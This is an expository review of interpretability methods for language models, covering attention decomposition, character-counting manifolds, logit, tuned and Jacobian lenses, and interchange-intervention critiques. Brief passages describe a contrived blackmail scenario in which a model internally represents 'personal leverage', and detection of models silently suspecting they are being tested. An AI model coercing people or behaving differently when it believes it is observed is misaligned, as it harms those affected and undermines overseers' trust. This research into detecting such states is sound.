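Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem of frozen attention. Before the final normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the vector x at the position that is attending and the vector y at the position it might attend to:

score = xᵀ W y

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. If x is a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions vᵢ, and y is a sum with strengths gⱼ and directions uⱼ, the score is a sum over pairs:

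score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. In the Aunt Sally example, earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to such a name and copy it. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to compute attention. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number of heads needed by more than half, which suggests that those other heads normally compensate.

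The method also revealed a condensed judgement that the earlier graphs had missed. Haiku was asked which year World War II ended and given the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, with 1945 as option B. The original graph showed only that information about "B" reached the answer. The new analysis showed "correct answer" features at 1945, which draw the attention of the heads that carry the letter to the output. When the researchers suppressed these features at option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. Such features can decide the answer just by directing attention, so an ordinary attribution graph may omit the most important summary in the computation.

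A position's attention score doesn't fully explain how much attention it receives, which also depends on the scores of other positions. A head may attend to one position mainly because the others scored poorly. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features.

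Two other approaches try to simplify this. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to use fewer attention connections. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attributed effects. Its graphs are easier to read, but they explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

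### Counting characters with many heads

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of information condensed across several components. It examines how Haiku continues text whose lines break at a fixed width, which requires predicting when the next word won't fit. In the main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. The model receives tokens with no indication of their lengths, so it must combine information from the whole line into one count.

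An attribution graph showed the mechanism in outline. Features for the position in the current line and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. These, together with features for the next word, promote a line break. The researchers had first tried probing and patching without a graph, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. A linear probe would also have been misleading, because it predicts the count almost perfectly after layer 1 (R² of 0.985) even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line.

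Ten features cover the possible counts in overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions.

A curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the width. As a simplified example, place a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k at 2k degrees. If an attention head rotates one of them by the equivalent of 5 characters, their dot product is

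cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The dot product is largest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k and would not peak there. On a circle it does peak there, but it falls only from 1 with 5 characters left to 0.94 with 15, so nearby counts are hard to distinguish. In six dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply, which makes them easier to distinguish.

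Haiku has "boundary heads" that perform this kind of rotation. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. A single head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the summed output of several heads with different offsets distinguishes these cases. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, and their sum forms a two-dimensional curve.

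The character count also comes from several heads. In the first layer, each counting head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The line break acts as an attention sink, and its share of the attention indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head's output corresponds to this number multiplied by the average token length, about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

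Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the main parts of this explanation with three kinds of test:

- They removed the six-dimensional count subspace at an early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing a random subspace of the same size served as the comparison.
- They replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar tests worked for the number of characters remaining.
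- They noticed that some of the heads also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Among 180 two-character strings, those that distracted the heads more also tended to change the prediction more.

The first two tests are good evidence of necessity, specificity and causal effect. The third is especially convincing because it changes only the text, so it can't put the model into a state that no text would produce. The tests provide less evidence about what each head contributes, which is inferred mainly from the heads' weights and outputs.

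Gurnee and colleagues also explain how later parts of the model use the result. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers leave open how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and how it handles words of more than one token.

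It isn't clear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in three open models' representations of bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. Quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count is a summary because it combines information across positions, so this finding limits how far the line-length result generalises.

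Finding these features automatically is also difficult. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) reports that automatic descriptions of position-tracking features can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with Haiku, where dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell the features apart only after measuring them on artificial texts with known line widths.

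## Translating an internal state into words

Features in a circuit graph need labels, and the texts that activate a feature can suggest the wrong one. In their 2026 work on verbalizable representations, Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature in a Claude model that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' papers. It activates on technical prose about neutron capture, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, which could suggest the label "technical writing". When they converted the feature's direction into vocabulary words, however, the top ones included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the feature during a contrived blackmail scenario reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 in 50 to 10 in 50.

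A lens converts a vector from inside the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Lenses need no labelled examples or trained dictionary, so researchers can use them with little setup to look for a summary whose content nobody has guessed in advance.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's own last step to an earlier vector h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

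Here norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. This is reasonable near the end of the model, because the last few layers add relatively little to the residual stream, but it can fail badly in earlier layers. Suppose layer 10 stores "spider" in the first coordinate, and a later layer copies it to the second, where the unembedding matrix reads it. The logit lens at layer 10 uses the second coordinate too, so it does not detect "spider", even though later layers can use that information.

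*J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top words are generic continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The tuned lens corrects for changing coordinates by learning a linear map and a constant for each layer. But because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, it translates anything in an early vector that helps to guess the answer into the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues tested a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

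In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's learned linear map was almost the identity, so the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because it adds a constant, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict better without extracting anything more from the activation.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a causal question: if we nudge the vector at one position slightly, how do the model's outputs change? Let h(ℓ,t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let z(t′) be the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. For a small nudge δ,

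change in z(t′) ≈ [∂z(t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)] δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions t, over later positions t′, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

They then apply the usual last step:

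Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model likely to output from what it does in one particular sentence. Here is an invented example of how a nudge along a "spider" direction might affect two words:

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
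| Ask how many legs it has | 1% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.02 |

For a question about legs, the Jacobian for that prompt alone would translate the direction as "eight", while the Jacobian averaged across prompts translates it as "spider". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method.

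If u is the vector that the unembedding uses to score a word, with the fixed part of the normalisation folded in, the word's lens direction is v = Jᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that even after averaging, v is still the steepest direction, to first order, for raising the word's average score across contexts. This holds because averaging the score's gradients gives the gradient of its average.

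Like attribution patching, the lens extrapolates from a slope, because it multiplies J by the whole activation rather than by a small change in it. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead uses a separate linear map for each input. It alters the gradient computation so that the Jacobian for one input nearly exactly reproduces the model's prediction on that input. This map is far more accurate for its own text, but it mixes the general meaning of a direction with its role in that text.

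### Why use slopes instead of fitting a map?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both put a linear map before the unembedding, but they behave very differently, partly because the tuned lens fits its map to data and so picks up correlations. Suppose a final value is y = x + c, where x is in the vector being read, c comes from an earlier position, and c is usually twice x. A regression of y on x, like the tuned lens, gives a slope of 3, while the derivative used by the Jacobian lens, with the earlier position held fixed, is 1.

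Nanda (2026) gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. A regression captures what the model will probably compute next when it represents "basketball". An infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger much of that computation, so it better reflects what the vector already contains.

Including future positions also seems to matter. At the end of "Michael Jordan", a model's internal state already represents his sport, just as it represents facts about Beats Music at "Music". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later, so a lens that counts later outputs can detect it. Nanda reads the published comparisons as showing that versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly, while Gurnee and colleagues emphasise that the variants gave fairly consistent results.

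The three lenses were compared on six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate word, which is neither in the prompt nor the next output. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens found almost none in the poetry and word-association prompts. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

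This is good evidence that predicting the output is the wrong test for a lens meant to reveal intermediate steps. But the recovery test is lenient, because a word counts as found if it ranks highly at any layer. The same rule applies to all three lenses, so the comparison is fair, but the test doesn't measure how often a lens lists a concept that the model isn't using.

### The J-space

A model has more vocabulary tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions can usually be combined to produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that are combinations of only a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients.

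For example, suppose three word directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only one word is allowed, the J-space consists of three rays. A vector of length 1 that points 10° away from a ray is only 0.17 from the J-space, while one halfway between two rays is 0.87 away. If two words are allowed, the J-space is the entire plane. In a real model, the J-space consists of many overlapping cones, each built from a different small set of words.

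The researchers split an activation using gradient pursuit, an approximate method that selects directions step by step and adjusts their coefficients. The result is the J-space component, and the rest of the activation lies outside J-space. Gradient pursuit gives a less repetitive list of words than ranking them by score, where "limit", "limits" and "Limit" can take up several places. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both kinds of list to describe directions in words.

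Other groups of words could fit an activation almost as well, and the pursuit can select tokens that are close but wrong. For an arithmetic problem with the intermediate value 21, the selected tokens included "twent", "26" and "29". The researchers grouped these under "21", which is sensible when the right answer is known but risky otherwise.

### How much it holds, and where

Useful readouts come from a middle band of layers, which in Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Within the band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the list across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the lists shift to predictions of the next token.

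These measurements rely on the lens, so the band could be an artefact of the method. Gurnee and colleagues tested this without the lens by replacing a country's name in ordinary sentences with a blend of two countries' starting vectors and varying the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it switched abruptly. Something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still hold content that could be put into words with a better lens.

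*J-Space* estimated the number of active directions by adding lens directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 in the middle band. Together they explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* cautions that this 10% is a share of variance, not of dimensions or information. Much of the rest of the activation seems to be bookkeeping. For example, one sparse-autoencoder feature outside the J-space detects the first digit of a page range in a citation.

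Dehaene and colleagues point out that 25 directions should not be counted as 25 separate ideas, because several words may describe the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words, applying the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read.

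The comma's vector evidently points towards animals in general rather than storing 80 separate ones, and the lens shows this as a list of many animals. When an animal list switched to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour. The comma's vector is the kind of summary that the experiments on punctuation tested for, except that it holds a category instead of a positive or negative label. The six-word limit applies only to what the lens can read at one position. The model can still use attention to retrieve earlier words from their own positions.

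The limit also depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to keep two topics in mind while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same token. But a topic and the answer to a mental calculation rarely appeared together. When one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control.

### Evidence that later parts read it

Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's weights to find out whether later parts of the model are built to read the J-space. They fed single directions into the next MLP layer and measured the gain, which is the length of the output relative to that for random directions. In the middle band, the gain rose to roughly 10 for lens directions and stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write.

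The method itself partly produces this result. Lens directions are computed by multiplying by the Jacobian, which already includes the next MLP layer, so they are biased towards whatever the later layers amplify. A stricter comparison would be to take random output directions back through the same Jacobian. Sparse-autoencoder directions help address this bias because training a dictionary doesn't involve later layers, and those most closely aligned with a few lens words also had the highest gain. The measurement still tests one direction at a time, and an MLP layer may respond differently when the rest of a normal activation is present.

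The researchers looked for attention heads that strongly transmit lens directions from one position to another and keep different words distinct. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 1% of heads in the middle band. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens words remained, compared with 86% after zeroing random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

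The effect was much larger on a task that requires the model to report a concept from an earlier position. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, added one word's lens direction throughout the user's message, and asked it to name the thought. Removing the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the random heads did not reduce it.

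Matching the random heads by layer avoids the main weakness of the experiments on the synergistic core, which compared heads at different depths. The result is fairly strong evidence that these heads carry the planted word to where the model uses it. However, the researchers selected the heads for their ability to transmit lens directions, and the planted thought was a lens direction. The survival of lens words on ordinary text is a smaller effect, but it is closer to what the heads normally do.

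### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, so it shows only parts of the name when a concept has no single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", "blackmail" as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The list of tokens also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to handle longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it, and averaged the model's activations just before the word was due. The template is then

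template(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where μ(w) is the average for word w, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The template lens recovered unspoken words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse with length. But it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, because it also depends on correlations.

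Some states may not correspond to any word, but the lens still produces a ranking for them, just as it would for a random vector. Checking whether a few words stand out sharply from the rest is a partial safeguard. Gurnee and colleagues found that most readouts in the middle band made sense, but some did not, and they don't know whether those were noise or content they failed to recognise.

The vocabulary also affects which concepts researchers can find. Qwen's includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found these tokens in readouts of puns, crossword clues and ambiguous lines of poetry, particularly at punctuation and line breaks. Steering against them made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but removing them had little effect. The researchers suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar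 states that a single-token lens can't express.

The absence of a word from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how many characters were in a line, the lens showed number words at 20 positions for the same passage. The model can evidently use a count that the lens doesn't reveal. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores line length along a curve.

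### Does the lens work on other models?

Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation and included a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The group fitted the lens with 25 passages instead of 1,000. This should make little difference, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that a lens fitted with 10 passages still beat the other two lenses.

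The results were mixed:

- The lens recovered unspoken words in the multilingual and typing-error prompts. Scores on word association were low, but Nanda counts this as a success because related words ranked highly and the test accepted only one answer.
- Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while copying text had a moderate effect on the readout. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported.
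- The layers formed several overlapping bands, less distinct than in Sonnet 4.5.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and the two-hop facts were inconclusive, because swapping in the answer worked better than swapping in the intermediate step.

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the failures. The claim that the lens can reveal unspoken concepts does seem to have replicated, but the replication gives much less support to the detailed structure reported for Sonnet 4.5.

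Smaller demonstrations agree with the basic claim. In Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* found that "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, earlier than with the logit lens. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public tool, shows the same word for a similar question in Qwen, and has since added ten more models. These single, well-known examples show that the method runs on other models, but they don't establish how reliable it is.

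An independent test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This next-token result doesn't contradict the original results, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst next-token predictor in Sonnet 4.5. But it also did worse on words up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem for a method that averages over future outputs. The test did not check whether the lens can find unspoken intermediate words, which is the lens's main purpose.

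Another experiment on GPT-2 medium suggests a cause. A few directions dominated the Jacobian and gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved agreement with the model's predictions, and at layer 12 the result slightly beat the logit lens (0.294 to 0.275). The logit lens is the case where J is the identity, so this change blends the two lenses. Nobody has established how large a model must be before the Jacobian lens is clearly worth using on its own.

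### From words to sentences

Other methods produce sentences, which can express relations that a word list can't. One inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the same model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder jointly trains one model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description.

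Made-up claims are harder to notice in a fluent description. The describing model can write what is plausible in the situation, and the reconstructing model can learn to use details of the wording that have little to do with whether the description is true. Even a good reconstruction doesn't verify every claim, because the reconstructing model may ignore the false ones. A useful check would be to delete or reverse one claim at a time and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the claim carries information about the activation, though the two models could still be using its words to encode something other than their ordinary meaning.

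Gurnee and colleagues try to limit this problem with an "oracle lens". The lens also writes phrases, but a separate model, trained beforehand and then frozen, converts each phrase into a direction. The reconstruction must be a non-negative sum of those directions, so the two models can't adapt to each other. In Haiku 4.5, these reconstructions explained 31% of the variance of the rescaled activations. At the end of an email in the blackmail scenario, one of the lens's phrases was "personal leverage over him". At most positions the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and closing tags they often commented on the situation. Continuations sampled from Haiku 4.5 at the same places contained no such comments, so the phrases were not simply predictions of the next words.

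Researchers can also check an internal state's description against a method that could fail in different ways. In transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, an autoencoder's descriptions indicated at 198 positions that the model suspected a test without having mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues scored these positions and 594 others by how strongly the Jacobian lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.853. Nanda treats this as some corroboration, but notes that both methods may depend on the same structure in the model's embeddings.

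A more informative test is to change the state in a known way and check that the description changes with it. As expected, steering the model towards "test" raised the lens score and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it in all six sets of evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

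The autoencoder and the Jacobian lens sometimes disagree. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those early positions. An automated investigator using the lens lost points for reporting that absence, because the scoring treated the autoencoder's descriptions as correct. But the autoencoder may have described a representation that didn't exist, or the lens may have missed a real one. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could replace the early activations with those from a similar message that got an English reply, and check whether the Russian reply becomes less likely.

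## Interchange tests and the ways they mislead

Replacing an activation is a stricter test when researchers can predict exactly how the output should change. In an interchange intervention, they derive this prediction from an algorithm they think the network implements. This is the strictest commonly used test of whether a network uses an intermediate result, but a network can pass it without implementing the algorithm.

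### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The hypothesis must also say where the partial sum is, for example in the residual stream at the final position after layer 10. Researchers run the model on a base problem, 2 + 3 + 4, and on a source problem, 7 + 5 + 1. They then rerun the base problem with the activation at that place taken from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the model adds 12 and 4 and answers 16, which is wrong for both problems. Other contents would give other answers:

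| What the swapped activation contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 9 |
| a + b | 16 |
| Only a | 14 |
| Only b | 11 |
| b + c | 8 |
| The finished answer | 13 |

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define for neural networks. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a part of the network's activations, plus a function τ that translates activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i,

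τ(network on x after i) = algorithm on τ(x) after τ(i)

Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Nobody can test every intervention, so researchers usually insert only values that the network produces on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that this weaker requirement is the same relation restricted to certain states.

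Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. It needs a baseline, because a swap that doesn't change the output counts as a success whenever the predicted answer matches the original. With yes-or-no answers, chance accuracy is about 50%.

Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the swapped activation contains a sum or the separate numbers that make it up. If it contained 7 and 5 separately, and the model added all three numbers at the end, the answer would also be 16.

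### Learning which directions to swap

A variable may not correspond to any particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes whether two bits, p and q, are both 1. It stores them in two neurons, rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The base input has p = 0, q = 1, and the source input has p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the answer to "true", but replacing the first neuron's value gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If we undo the rotation first, p and q become separate coordinates, and replacing the first coordinate gives h₁ + h₂ = 1.88, which is "true".

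Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation, R, for a real network. It rotates both activations, takes k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

new h = Rᵀ [first k coordinates of R h(source); other coordinates of R h(base)]

For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. Training adjusts R to minimise

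loss = −Σ log p(predicted answer | base input, new h)

The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, researchers choose k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k instead.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. A, A, B, B counts as true because the objects in each pair are equal, and A, B, C, D does because they are unequal in both pairs. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the results. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while the best alignment with groups of single neurons reached 73%. Both figures are the best of three runs, measured on training data.

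To check whether the coordinates DAS had found encode a relation or only the identities of the things it relates, the researchers trained a second rotation inside those coordinates. In this network, they couldn't extract the first object's identity from the "first pair is equal" coordinates (51% accuracy). But in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the coordinates for "this word entails that word" split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Both variables had scored 100% on the ordinary interchange test, but only the equality variable is a summary that replaces the information it was computed from.

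### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use. This can happen with just two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on which of two names comes first in a sentence, but it is disconnected, meaning that no later component reads it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but later components would react if it changed.

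Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0). Swapping either coordinate, or both, leaves the output unchanged. Now swap along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2:

new h = h(base) + [v · (h(source) − h(base))] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The value along the diagonal differs between the two inputs because of the disconnected component, and patching it changes the output through the dormant component. DAS searches for any direction with the desired effect, so it can find this diagonal.

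MLP layers have many disconnected directions, meaning directions of neuron activity that have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect-object task to find two directions for the order of the names, one among the neurons of an MLP layer that hardly matters for the task and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap. For the residual stream, "disconnected" meant outside the dimensions that the main name-mover heads read.

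| What they swapped | Fall in the margin, MLP neurons | Fall in the margin, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended result of this swap. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

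Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and call such directions facts about the geometry of representations. They argue that the removal test can reject a faithful direction. In their example, a network has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, so the third value carries x. Swapping that value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but after they remove the direction's disconnected part, the same swap gives only 1.8.

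This example depends on leaving the direction shortened after the removal, but the swap formula that Makelov and colleagues use requires a length of 1. Rescaling the direction to that length gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The example is therefore a poor guide to MLP layers with hundreds of outputs.

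The reply's other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large effect on the margin matters because several components often contribute to one signal. But changing the answer more often wouldn't have settled the main question, since the diagonal swap in the two-coordinate example could change it every time. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction, they point out, may have learned only to return the source's answer.

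Wu and colleagues also looked for the order of the names in the attention heads of the same layer. Interchange accuracy was 0% for each head alone, below 20% for the two most important heads together, and about 70% for the residual stream. They suggest that the heads need to act together. But interchange accuracy counts only changed answers, so heads that each add an independent amount to the margin could produce the same pattern.

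### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
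- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice, though they note that the third can fail. The theorem is plausible because each activation identifies its input, so a complex enough map can recover the input, compute a + b itself, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

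The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The maps were reversible neural networks of varying size. On the paired-objects task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks. For the indirect-object task, the researchers tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was perfect in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after full training, but the researchers could align the algorithm with them too.

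The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Researchers can also restrict the map to a rotation, which still lets the swapped coordinates contain a curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, swapping six dimensions was enough to change the character count, even though the count doesn't lie along a line.

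### Several explanations for the same network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the exclusive-or of a and b. A network can do this in several ways, such as combining "a or b" with "a and b", or combining "a but not b" with "b but not a".

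The researchers tested two algorithms and found alignments for both, 159 in total. They also found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. A circuit only had to reproduce the answers to four combinations of bits, which is a weak requirement. The 159 alignments are more troubling because each had an interchange accuracy of 100%.

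Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. These networks are tiny, so the counts don't carry over to language models. Researchers can rule out explanations for a language model using far more varied inputs, but a test with one yes-or-no variable and a few templates uses little of that variety.

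Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that explanations needn't be unique if they predict or control behaviour. That is sensible for someone who wants to steer a model. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which intermediate result the model uses, because the competing explanations involve different intermediate results.

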